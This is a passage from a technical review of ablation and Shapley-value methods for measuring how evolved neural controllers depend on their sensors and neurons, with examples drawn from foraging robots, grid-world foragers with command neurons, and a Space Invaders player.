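Suppose a robot's pheromone reading p is 1 near a mark and −1 elsewhere, and the robot is near a mark 60% of the time, so p averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Its turning speed is max(0, −p), so it drives straight near marks and turns at speed 1 elsewhere. The common replacement values for p affect its driving very differently.

| Replacement | What the network receives | How the robot drives |
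|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | The true reading | Turns 40% of the time, when it has left the marks |
| Constant +1 | "Always near a mark" | Never turns |
| Constant −1 | "Never near a mark" | Always turns |
| Zero | A value the sensor never gives | Never turns |
| Average, 0.2 | A value the sensor never gives | Never turns |
| Random noise, +1 or −1 | A rapid flicker | Turns half the time, at random |
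| Its own readings, shuffled | A flicker with the right proportions | Turns 40% of the time, at random |
| Readings from another trial, in order | Realistic stretches, unrelated to where the robot is | Turns 40% of the time, in the wrong places |

The last row comes closest to removing only the information. The robot turns as often as before and in stretches of realistic length, but no longer in response to the marks. Shuffling breaks up those stretches, and in a recurrent network the resulting rapid flicker may put the memory into a state that never occurs in normal use.

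Average and resampled readings are easy to confuse. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, for language models, that the first method feeds in the average value, while the second averages the effects of many different values. In the table, the robot never turns when given the average reading, but turns 40% of the time when given resampled readings.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods delete only information that varies and preserve whatever is constant. They therefore suit idle sensors, such as the lone robot's proximity inputs. The network may use an idle sensor's constant reading as a bias, and setting the input to zero could remove that bias, as with the rover's gas detector.

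Zero isn't always the harshest choice, though. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) disabled parts of image-recognition networks and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to an average value. The right neutral value depends on what a channel represents. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) disables a walking robot's output commands by setting them to neutral values. It uses zero for commands that adjust a default, but 125 newtons per supporting leg for the vertical force, because the legs would stop holding the robot up if that force were zero.

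Another option is to search for the constant that does the least harm, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). For a controller, the loss would be

full performance − best performance with the input fixed at any constant

This measure avoids attributing to the sensor a loss caused by a misleading replacement value. For NEATFA's pheromone input, the best constant must do at least as well as +1, so the measured loss is at most about half of the yield.

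We can also show that an input matters without finding a neutral value. *Null importance* (2026) defines an input as causally relevant if at least two settings of it lead to different outcomes. If the same NEATFA controller produced clearly different yields with pheromone at +1 and at −1, that would be enough to show that the pheromone input matters.

How much the choice of replacement values matters depends on how much of the system we replace. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests components of language models. When it removed one component, replacing it with zeros, averages or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only a small set of components and replaced everything else, the model made the same prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. A search for a minimal set of inputs also keeps some inputs and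 replaces the rest, so NEATFA's counts of 51, 39 and 50 may depend heavily on the replacement constants.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for parts of a language model that take over when other parts fail. Its ranking remained stable whether the ablation used zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise.

### Combinations that evolution never tested

The main objection to input ablation is that it feeds the network combinations of readings that never occur. Selection only acts on what a controller does in the situations it meets, so it has not shaped the controller's response to an impossible combination. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises this objection to shuffling inputs, and its full title adds that measuring importance properly requires at least one more model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli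 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data set in which shuffling ages creates retired children. The equivalent in NEATFA would be a robot that senses bright nest light on all four sides at once while metres away from the nest.

One reply is to choose replacements that fit the other readings. Borgonovo and colleagues predict an input from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses:

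new value = predicted value + shuffled prediction error

They first convert the readings to a bell-curve scale, because otherwise some of the new values still fall outside the data. This works better for continuous readings than for yes-or-no ones like pheromone.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply a similar idea to agents. They point out that an agent has no reason to treat a placeholder as a sign that a reading is missing, so they instead average the agent's action probabilities over all the situations in which the remaining readings occur. The resulting policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only those readings. *ReShap* (2026) handles missing readings in the same way.

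But realistic replacements can make a sensor look irrelevant when the controller uses it. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a car passes a sign at each of two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. If we remove the first arrow and fill it in from the distance, we always get "right", so removing the arrow appears to make no difference. Shapley values calculated this way give the arrow and the distance equal credit.

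Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. If a function returns its first input, the second is irrelevant, even if the two always match. They argue that to find out what an input does, we should change it and leave the others alone, even though this breaks the usual links between them. They tested the two approaches on linear functions, where the right answer is known, and breaking the links gave smaller errors.

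That test doesn't address the hard part of the objection, because a linear function behaves the same way everywhere, while a neural network may behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) illustrates this with a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Changing one input alone produces combinations to which the model was never exposed, so its outputs for them are weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

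I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions, and the right replacement depends on the question. To learn what the network does with its pheromone input, we have to vary that input independently of the others. To learn whether performance depends on information that no other sensor supplies, we should keep the links between inputs intact. To learn what happens when the sensor breaks, we should use the reading that a broken sensor gives. The objection about strange input combinations doesn't apply in that last case, because the robot would face the same combination if its sensor broke.

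Other remedies change the controller. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a medical classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of a brain scan. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that those on incomplete inputs match those on complete inputs as closely as possible. For NEATFA's two wheel speeds, the correction would need only six numbers. But it partly retrains the controller to manage without the missing input, so tests on the corrected controller may understate how much the original relied on that input.

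*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) goes further, describing controllers for hot plasma that were trained from the start with random sensors switched off. One controller trained with only 10% of its sensors off rarely had fewer than about 80 working. When it had to run on far fewer, it performed poorly whichever sensors were left on. Training with missing inputs therefore helps only with losses of roughly the size used in training.

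### A better test for NEATFA

A stronger version of the NEATFA study would be affordable:

1. Run every condition on at least 20 food layouts, using the same layouts throughout, and report the average difference from the intact controller with its margin of error.
2. Use at least three replacements: a constant that the sensor really gives, its average, and a sequence recorded in another trial. For yes-or-no inputs, try both constants.
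3. Disable related inputs together. The four nest-light readings belong in one group, and a recorded sequence should replace all four at once so that they stay consistent.
4. Test every combination of groups. Six groups have only 64 combinations, which is enough to find every minimal set and any backup such as the compass.
5. Run the proximity tests in a swarm as well as with a lone robot.

With 20 layouts and three replacements, the lone-robot tests take 3,800 trials per controller. In 2017, evolving a controller for one layout took 100 networks over 300 generations, or at least 30,000 trials, so the full set of tests would need about an eighth as many trials.

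The tests should also count pick-ups and deliveries separately, and log how far the robot strays from the nest and how sharply it turns. These records would distinguish a robot that never starts for home from one that can't find it. They would also reveal an input that affects the robot's behaviour but not its performance, like the arrow at the car's first junction, where both roads to the destination are equally long.

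Once a disabled input changes the robot's path, all its other readings change too. To isolate the immediate effect, we can save the network's inputs and internal state at several moments in a normal run, replace one input at each moment, and compare the actions. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) does this at 252 moments with six substitutions each, and measures the largest change in any part of the action. The substitutions include depth readings held low, held high and alternating between the two. For NEATFA, the same procedure would show whether the compass affects the wheels, and whether its effect grows when the pheromone input is fixed.

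## Grid-world foragers whose use of the senses changes after the first meal

A recurrent controller can respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on what happened earlier in the trial. In one well-studied example, a simulated forager often turns to inspect nearby items just after eating, but does so much less at other times. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, traced this change to a single hidden neuron. They called it a command neuron, after nerve cells that switch whole patterns of behaviour on and off in crayfish, sea slugs and lobsters.

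The agents live on a grid of 30 × 30 cells surrounded by walls. Thirty items of food lie in a food zone of 10 × 10 cells in the south-west corner, and 250 items of poison lie scattered over the whole grid. Each agent starts at a random place, lives for 150 time steps and scores

(food eaten − poison eaten) / 30

The agent has five sensory inputs. Four probes detect whether the agent's own cell and the three cells in front of it are empty or contain an item or a wall. In some versions they also detect a marked border around the food zone. The probes can't distinguish food from poison. The fifth input, smell, can, but only in the agent's own cell, and its reading is random when that cell is empty. Four motor neurons control moving forward, turning left, turning right and eating. The agent doesn't move or turn during a step in which it eats.

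Some agents, called S agents, had only these inputs. Others, called SP agents, also had two inputs for their grid coordinates. Neither type had a compass.

The networks had 15 to 50 neurons, including the sensory ones. Every motor and hidden neuron was either on (1) or off (0) and received links from all neurons, including itself. Evolution set only the weights, over 10,000 to 30,000 generations. The smallest S network had 150 weights.

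The food zone contains 30 items of food and, on average, about 28 items of poison, so an item there is food about half the time. Every item outside the zone is poison. The probe gives the same reading in both places, but turning to inspect an item is useful only inside the food zone.

### Exploring and grazing

The successful agents switched between two modes, exploring and grazing. While exploring, they moved in straight lines, turned at walls and mostly went past items to their side. While grazing, they turned towards such items and stayed within a small area. In both modes they ate any food they stepped on.

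To find out what controlled the mode, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped neurons, meaning that they held a neuron's activity fixed while the agent lived out its 150 steps. Clamping the command neuron on kept the agent exploring, and clamping it off kept it grazing, wherever it was. They measured the effects in one agent of each type:

| Agent and command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards an item at the side | Turns overall |
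|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| S, clamped on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| S, clamped off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% | 20.7% |
| SP, normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| SP, clamped on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| SP, clamped off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% | 25.6% |

The fourth column shows how often the agent turned to inspect an item on steps when one was to its side. The SP agent did this nearly eight times as often with the command neuron off as with it on, although the probes and all the weights were the same. The contrast was weaker for the S agent, which turned on 17.1% of these steps while exploring, too often to say that it ignored items at its side.

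These agents therefore rely on their side probes much more in one internal state than in the other, so a statement about reliance needs to specify the state. But they use smell in both states to decide whether to eat. Their ability to tell food from poison survived every manipulation of the hidden neurons, because it depends on direct links from the sensors to the motor neurons.

This evidence about the probes is indirect because Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped neurons and didn't disable any sensors. A direct test would disable the side probes with the command neuron clamped on, then with it clamped off, and compare the losses in performance.

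### The same switch, driven by different inputs

In SP agents, the command neuron was usually on outside the food zone and off inside it. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food from its corner to the middle of the northern wall, the neuron still switched off in the old corner. The agents grazed in the wrong place and scored close to zero, so they were relying on their coordinates.

When the agent faced away from the zone, the neuron also stayed off farther outside it, which helped the agent turn back after leaving by accident. No input gives the agent's direction, so the network presumably derives it from successive positions or its own recent moves.

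A map of where the S agents' command neuron was active looked much the same, even though these agents had no coordinates. But when the food zone moved, the map moved with it and the agents still did well. They also coped with two food zones, grazing in one and later finding the other. A map of where a neuron is active (its receptive field) therefore doesn't show which inputs drive it, whereas moving the food distinguished the two mechanisms.

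The S agents' command neuron works as a timer. Eating switches it off, which starts a spell of grazing. The other neurons send it a fluctuating signal that eventually becomes strong enough to switch it on again. A strong link from the neuron to itself then keeps it on until the next meal. The off periods lasted 4.7 steps on average. Every meal restarts the timer, and an agent that stops finding food soon goes back to exploring, although *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* describes the switch as happening at the first meal.

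Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the neuron with a simple random rule. The replacement switched off after each meal, then back on with probability p per step if the agent sensed a wall and q if it didn't. With the best values of p and q, the agent scored 0.39, and the best evolved agent scored 0.42. So a neuron that responds only to meals and walls is enough for about 93% of the score.

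In the best evolved agent, p was 0.51 and q was 0.08. The neuron would stay off for about 12 steps on average away from walls, but for only about two with a wall constantly in view. A wall reading during grazing therefore also makes the grazing end sooner.

The timer also depends on noise, which comes partly from the scattered items and partly from the random smell readings in empty cells. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues removed all the poison, which should have made the task easier, the agents' performance fell by 10% because the timer no longer worked properly. Fixing the smell reading at a constant value in empty cells might do similar harm, even though it would remove no information about food. A drop in performance after an ablation can therefore mean that the controller was using an input's randomness.

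### A gating neuron in numbers

In the S agent that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues analysed most closely, the command neuron adds its own weights to the motor neurons' sums when it is on. The weights from the sensors stay the same. A made-up motor neuron for left turns shows how this can change the effect of a probe. It switches on when the following sum is above zero:

sum = 2 × probe − 1 − 3.5 × command

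The probe looks at the cell ahead and to the left, and command is 1 while exploring and 0 while grazing.

| Probe detects | Reading | Sum while grazing | Sum while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1, no turn | −4.5, no turn |
| An item | 1 | 1, turn | −2.5, no turn |
| The food zone's border | 2 | 3, turn | −0.5, no turn |
| A wall | 3 | 5, turn | 1.5, turn |

The agent turns for anything except an empty cell while grazing, but only for walls while exploring. The probe's weight is 2 in both modes, so reading the weight can't reveal this difference. A working agent would also need its other probes to tell a wall ahead from one alongside.

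Averaging over a whole trial can also hide the agent's reliance on its probe during grazing. Suppose the agent explores for 120 steps and grazes for 30, and the probe detects an item on 30% of steps. Setting the probe to zero changes the agent's action on 9 of the 150 steps, or 6%. But all nine come during grazing, where they make up 30% of the steps, and they include every turn towards a possible meal.

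Clamping a gating neuron to its average can also produce behavior that matches neither of the agent's modes. In this example, the neuron is on for 120 of 150 steps, so its average is 0.8, and at that value it subtracts 2.8 from the sum. The agent then ignores items (2 − 1 − 2.8 = −1.8) but turns at the border (4 − 1 − 2.8 = 0.2). Later work by the same group often used stochastic ablation instead, which makes the neuron fire at random at its normal average rate. The agent then switches between its two real modes at the wrong times.

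### Predicting the effect of several ablations

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also clamped each hidden neuron of the closely analysed S agent to its average activity, one at a time. Only clamping the command neuron changed the score significantly. The other hidden neurons together produce the fluctuating signal that the timer needs, but because they are partly redundant, clamping them one at a time did not reveal this role.

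The group's first remedy was the performance prediction algorithm, which Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What*, introduced. It ablates many different sets of neurons, measures the agent's performance each time, and looks for one number per neuron that best predicts all the results. The prediction is

predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_N c_N)

where mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and cᵢ is the neuron's contribution value. The values are scaled so that their sizes, ignoring signs, add up to 1. The function f turns the total contribution of the intact neurons into a performance, as a fraction of the intact agent's. It can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls as the total rises.

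The algorithm fits f and the contribution values in turn:

1. Start with random contribution values.
2. Hold them fixed and find the rising curve f that best fits the measured performances, then smooth it.
3. Hold f fixed and adjust the contribution values to reduce the average squared error of the predictions. Rescale them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The curve lets the method handle redundancy. If two neurons can each do the whole job, like the two matching light sensors, the algorithm can give each a value of ½ and fit a curve with f(0) = 0, f(½) = 1 and f(1) = 1. This correctly predicts no loss when one neuron is missing and a complete loss when both are.

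Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a hand-made network of ten neurons, fitting it to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ablated and intact neurons. Single ablations missed three redundant neurons, while correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high value to a neuron that had no significant effect. The algorithm assessed all four neurons correctly, and its predictions on 230 test combinations correlated with the true performance at 0.998.

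They then applied it to three of the evolved foragers. On 100 test combinations for each, the correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. Even a rough method would have captured the general trend, because the test sets ranged from almost intact networks to almost completely disabled ones, but correlations this high make large errors unlikely.

The command neuron had a high contribution value in all three agents, but the importance of the motor neurons varied. Ablating a motor neuron here cut off its signals to the rest of the network but let it keep driving the agent. This had little effect on the agent with coordinates but a large effect on the other two, whose memory depends on feedback from the motor neurons. The available inputs thus affected which internal signals the controller came to rely on.

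In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed the approach into functional contribution analysis. It predicted the effects of multiple ablations significantly better than single-ablation results did. They also applied it to individual connections to identify a network's main functional backbone, which the wiring alone can't show when everything is connected.

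### Where one number per neuron fails

Good predictions don't guarantee that the contribution values are meaningful. For the two interchangeable neurons, values of 0.3 and 0.7 predict just as well as ½ and ½ if the curve is 0 at zero and has reached 1 by 0.3. The second neuron then appears more than twice as important as the first, although they do the same job. Having more neurons and more combinations usually narrows the range of values that fit, and Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report stable values for the evolved foragers.

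Some networks also can't be predicted with one value per neuron. The pair of hidden nodes whose effects cancel is a simple example. If removing either one ruins performance, both must have positive values, because f never falls as the total rises. Removing both should then be at least as bad as removing one, but it restores normal performance.

The solution is to give the pair its own value, which counts only when both neurons are intact. With −¼ for each neuron and +½ for the pair, the total is 0 when both are intact, −¼ when one is missing and 0 again when both are missing. A curve with f(−¼) = 0 and f(0) = 1 fits every case.

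*Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) reports that the more complex evolved controllers needed such values for groups of neurons. Ruppin concludes that dividing a task among individual regions is a gross oversimplification. But the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten neurons have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so someone has to find the few groups that matter.

Agents do not always evolve a command neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid instead of a corner, they still switched between modes, but no single neuron controlled the switch.

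### Shapley values for neurons and connections

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) replaced the fitted values with Shapley values. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, uses the formula from the four-sensor example, but the elements are neurons or connections, and v(S) is the agent's performance when only the elements in S are intact.

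This requires no curve fitting, and there is only one answer once all the performances are known. The two interchangeable neurons always get ½ each. Each neuron in the cancelling pair gets 0, because adding it lowers performance when the other is absent and raises it by the same amount when the other is present. The zeros are correct in that the agent does equally well without the pair, but they don't show how disastrous removing just one would be. Keinan and colleagues also measure the interactions between elements, which a list of separate contributions leaves out.

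Calculating exact Shapley values for the 100 connections among ten neurons would take 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, or about 10³⁰. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) therefore introduced versions that need far fewer experiments and tested them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. For comparison, averaging over 1,000 random orders of 100 connections takes about 100,000 experiments.

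Researchers have since applied the method beyond these agents. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used it on gene knockouts and the removal of living nerve cells. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied it to every neuron and connection of a game-playing network, and Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, extended it to networks with billions of parameters.

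### Parts that matter on only a few steps

The same research group later made the foraging task harder by requiring an agent to stand still on an item for an exact number of steps before it could eat. Some of the evolved networks used the same on–off neurons as before, while others used spiking neurons, which can build up a charge from earlier inputs until they fire.

In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used Shapley values to measure how evenly the work was spread over the neurons. In both kinds of network, the work was spread more evenly when waits were longer. The spiking networks concentrated it in fewer neurons, probably because a neuron that can build up a charge can count several steps by itself.

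In *Spikes that count*, Saggie, Keinan and Ruppin (2004) then used two measures to find which neurons needed this ability. They calculated the share of steps on which a neuron's stored charge changed whether it fired. They also calculated the Shapley value of the stored charge by removing it from every possible group of neurons and measuring the agent's score.

In an agent that had to wait seven steps, the charge stored in neuron 7 changed that neuron's firing on only about 3% of steps. But those were the steps when the agent was counting, and without the charge it couldn't eat at all. In two other neurons, the charge affected firing much more often but contributed little to the score. So how often a signal changes something inside a network is a poor guide to how much performance depends on that signal.

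The Shapley value reflects neuron 7's importance because it is based on the final score, but it doesn't show when the neuron matters. Scoring different parts of the task separately could show this. The performance prediction algorithm can already do so because it calculates a separate set of contribution values for each task. For the original foragers, one set could predict how quickly the agent first reaches the food zone and another how quickly it returns after leaving. Applying the same analysis to the sensory inputs would show which ones the agent needs to find the food zone and which it needs to stay there.

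## A Space Invaders player with every neuron and connection removed

A Shapley analysis needs scores from thousands of damaged versions of a network, so it suits small networks that play fast games. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used NEAT to evolve a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They removed each of its 19 neurons and 51 connections, alone and in combination. Cutting one connection made the player freeze, and also cutting a second got it playing again.

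### The player and its scores

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their shots. Software reduces each frame to 2,679 pixels that are either on or off. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it, reduces these pixels to six numbers. The evolved controller receives the six numbers for each of two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving.

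That makes 12 inputs, which are labelled with negative numbers. There is one hidden node, and the six outputs, labelled 0 to 5, stand for the six possible actions. Output 0 means "no action" and output 4 means "move right and fire".

Fakhar and Hilgetag ran NEAT 32 times, with 128 networks per generation and up to 128 generations, and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. In later tests, that network averaged only 337 points. The 32 runs could involve more than half a million evaluations, so the highest score was probably due in large part to luck.

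| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,652 |
| Evolved network | 337 |
| Evolved network, fed random noise | 175 |
| Random actions | 148 |
| Evolved network, weights shuffled | 129 |

The network clearly learned something, but its score is only about an eighth of the way from random play to human play. Feeding it noise amounts to ablating all 12 inputs at once, and lowers its score by 162 points. So a little under half of its score depends on information about the game, at least when noise is the replacement value. The rest comes from behavior that earns points regardless of what is on the screen.

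### One part at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a connection by stopping it from passing on any value, and removed a neuron by cutting all the connections into and out of it. Each damaged network played 8,192 games, in 512 samples of 16.

Removing input −1 or input −9 did the most harm of any neuron, and removing most of the others made little difference. The results for single connections partly agreed, since cutting −1→4 or −9→2 also did serious damage. But cutting the link from node 0 to itself did the most harm of all. Removing node 0, which cuts that link and ten others, did no harm, so at least one of the other ten must cause the damage when the self-link is missing.

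Similarly, cutting −1→4 lowered the score, but removing node 4 with all its links, including that one, raised it. This may be partly because removing an output doesn't remove its action. An output with no links stays at a constant level set by its bias, and the agent can still choose it if the other outputs are lower. For node 0, with a bias of −0.9, a plain sigmoid gives a level of 0.29.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that changed the correlations most tended to lower the score most. Both measures come from the same damaged networks, so this agreement isn't independent support for the ranking from single removals. If another part of the network hides the effect of a removal, it may well hide it in both measures. The changes in correlation had no relationship to the Shapley values.

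Removing one part at a time can mislead even in a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) removed single transistors from a simulation of the processor in early Atari consoles and checked whether each of three games, including Space Invaders, would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, which could wrongly suggest that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

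Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any one game. Testing transistors in combination wouldn't solve this, because whether a game starts is too crude a measure of what an adding circuit does. They suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The Space Invaders score is also fairly crude, because it combines dodging and shooting in one number.

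### Estimating Shapley values from sampled orders

Fakhar and Hilgetag then applied the method that Keinan and colleagues had developed on evolved agents like the grid-world foragers. With 51 connections there are 2⁵¹ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, so they had to sample. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, who used the method on stroke patients, give the estimate as

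γ̂ᵢ = (1/m) Σ_R [ v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R)) ]

Here R runs over m randomly chosen orders of the elements, Sᵢ(R) is the set of elements before i in R, and v is again the score with only the given elements intact. Each order takes only about as many tests as there are elements, because the score after adding one element is also the score before adding the next.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This required about 70,000 different damaged networks, each playing 16 games. Exact values for the neurons alone would have required 2¹⁹ = 524,288 networks, seven or eight times as many.

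The new ranking differed from the old one:

| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Node 0 | No harm | Highest of all neurons |
| Self-link 0→0 | Most harmful cut | Highest of all connections |
| Link −1→4 | Serious harm | Second highest of all connections |
| Link −4→0 | No particular change | The only large negative value |

Input −4 also had a negative value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag traced to its connection to node 0. As a check, they repeated the connection analysis while feeding the network noise. No connection contributed much, as expected of a player that can't respond to the game.

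They interpret the values as shares of the full score, so a part with a value of 80 would account for about 24% of the 337 points. This holds only if the network scores zero with everything removed, because the values add up to the difference between the full score and that baseline. Kaufman and colleagues define the baseline as zero. But a Space Invaders player with no connections still has constant outputs, so it repeats one action. If that action includes firing, it will probably hit something. If it scored 148, the same as random play, the values would add up to 189, and a part with a value of 80 would account for about 42% of the total.

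### A push and a brake

To find out why the self-link matters, Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the network's activity during play:

1. Input −4 has a strong link to node 0, which pushes up the output for "no action".
2. The self-link is negative, so it acts as a brake: when node 0 rises, the link pushes it back down. In the intact network, other actions win.
3. With the self-link cut, node 0 follows input −4 upwards. Input −1, which drives "move right and fire", tends to fall when input −4 rises. After about 150 time steps, node 0 overtakes node 4. The agent then chooses "no action" far too often, and its score collapses.
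4. With −4→0 cut as well, nothing pushes node 0 up, and the agent plays normally again.

This is a paradoxical ablation effect, in which a second removal restores what the first one destroyed. Scoring normal play as 1 and a frozen player as 0, and leaving the other 49 connections intact, gives a simplified version:

| Link −4→0 | Self-link | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
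| Cut | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Each link's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when both links start cut and are added back in each of the two possible orders. Adding the self-link first changes nothing, but adding it after −4→0 raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is +½. Adding −4→0 first lowers the score from 1 to 0, but adding it after the self-link changes nothing, so its value is −½. The two values sum to zero because the agent plays just as well with both links as with neither. Removing only the self-link does damage, but removing only −4→0 does not, unlike the earlier pair of cancelling hidden nodes, where removing either one did damage.

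No actual removal changes the score by ½, though, and the average doesn't show how much the effect of −4→0 depends on the self-link. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives another small nonlinear network in which the effect of altering one path, with the rest of the network intact, differs from that path's Shapley value.

This explanation doesn't fit the combining rule that the published wiring diagram gives for node 0. The rule is "max", meaning that the node takes the largest of its weighted inputs instead of adding them up. Removing an input can never make the largest one bigger, so under that rule cutting the self-link couldn't raise node 0's value. Either the label is wrong or the explanation leaves something out. The effect on play is still clear, because the score recovered when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut both links.

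The push and the brake also can't explain the ranking of the neurons. The player freezes when the push remains without the brake, but no combination of removed neurons produces that condition, because removing node 0 cuts both links and removing input −4 cuts only the push. Yet node 0 has the highest value of any neuron, and input −4 has a negative value. Both must matter for some other reason, in networks that have already lost other neurons. One possible reason is node 0's bias. When the other outputs have lost their inputs, the constant level of a disconnected node 0 may be high enough to win, whereas an intact self-link would hold it lower.

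### Measuring pairs of connections

Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for other pairs like this one by calculating an interaction for every pair of connections:

I(i, j) = γ(i and j together) − γ(i with j removed) − γ(j with i removed)

The first term is the Shapley value of the pair when both elements are always added or removed together. The other two are the values of each element in a network that permanently lacks the other. A positive result means the pair contributes more than its members do separately (synergy), and a negative result indicates redundancy. For the push and the brake, the three terms are 0, −1 and 0, so the interaction is 0 − (−1) − 0 = +1. For the two matching light sensors in the four-input controller, at full light, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

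They then defined a paradoxical effect by two conditions:

γ(i with j removed) < 0 and I(i, j) + γ(i with j removed) > 0

The left side of the second condition is what i contributes when j is intact. So i does harm when j is missing and helps when j is present, as −4→0 does harm without the brake. (The paper's summary in words says the reverse, but the formula matches the mechanism.)

If both conditions hold, the interaction must be positive. Fakhar and Hilgetag report finding paradoxical effects mostly among synergistic pairs, but this follows from the definition and isn't a discovery about the network.

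The second condition is also stricter than the push-and-brake explanation requires. In the simplified version, −4→0 contributes exactly zero when the self-link is intact, so the pair would fail the test. In the real network, the pair passed and was the most prominent case. Either −4→0 helps in some damaged networks, or sampling error raised the estimate above zero.

Sampling error is a concern because they used only 100 orders for the interactions instead of 1,000. To limit false positives, they kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. There are 1,275 pairs of connections, so nearly 60 would pass even if every interaction were normally distributed noise. The evidence for the push and the brake is much stronger because it includes a direct test of cutting both links. The other paradoxical pairs need the same test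 before they can be counted.

Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. Zavaglia and colleagues describe how damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a second injury on the other side, to the superior colliculus (a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes and attention), can partly restore it. One theory is that the first injury leaves a competing region too strong, and the second removes that region. The Space Invaders network's weights never change, so it shows that competition between two outputs is enough to produce such an effect without healing or relearning. It doesn't show that the effect arises the same way in cats or people.

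### Does the player rely on input −4?

Cutting only the link from input −4 to node 0 doesn't change how well the player does, which suggests that the player doesn't rely on input −4. In the strict sense of reliance, this test is enough to show that the intact player doesn't need the information the link carries. Someone reading the weights would probably conclude that the player does rely on input −4, because the link is strong. The Shapley value suggests that the link hinders the player.

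Evolution could have reached the same performance more simply by deleting −4→0. Fakhar and Hilgetag infer that it instead added the self-link to cancel a harmful input. The first networks had no recurrent links, so the self-link must have arisen during evolution. But it may have come first, perhaps for some other reason, and a later mutation could then have strengthened −4→0 without doing harm. Replaying the network's ancestors would show which happened.

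A part with a negative Shapley value may still be useful. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which biologists destroyed pairs of nerve cells in a small worm, *C. elegans*, and tested how well it moved towards attractive chemicals. One pair, called ASH, had a negative value. Other experiments show that these cells help the worm avoid toxic chemicals, which this test didn't score. Scoring dodging and shooting separately would show whether input −4 has a similar hidden use.

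It's also hard to say what the player would be relying on, because input −4 is one of the autoencoder's codes, not the position of an alien or a shot. One way to interpret the code would be to change it, run the second half of the autoencoder and see which pixels change in the rebuilt picture. Even this might miss important details, because the autoencoder gets about 98.8% of pixels right, which leaves around 32 wrong pixels per frame, and a shot probably covers only a few.

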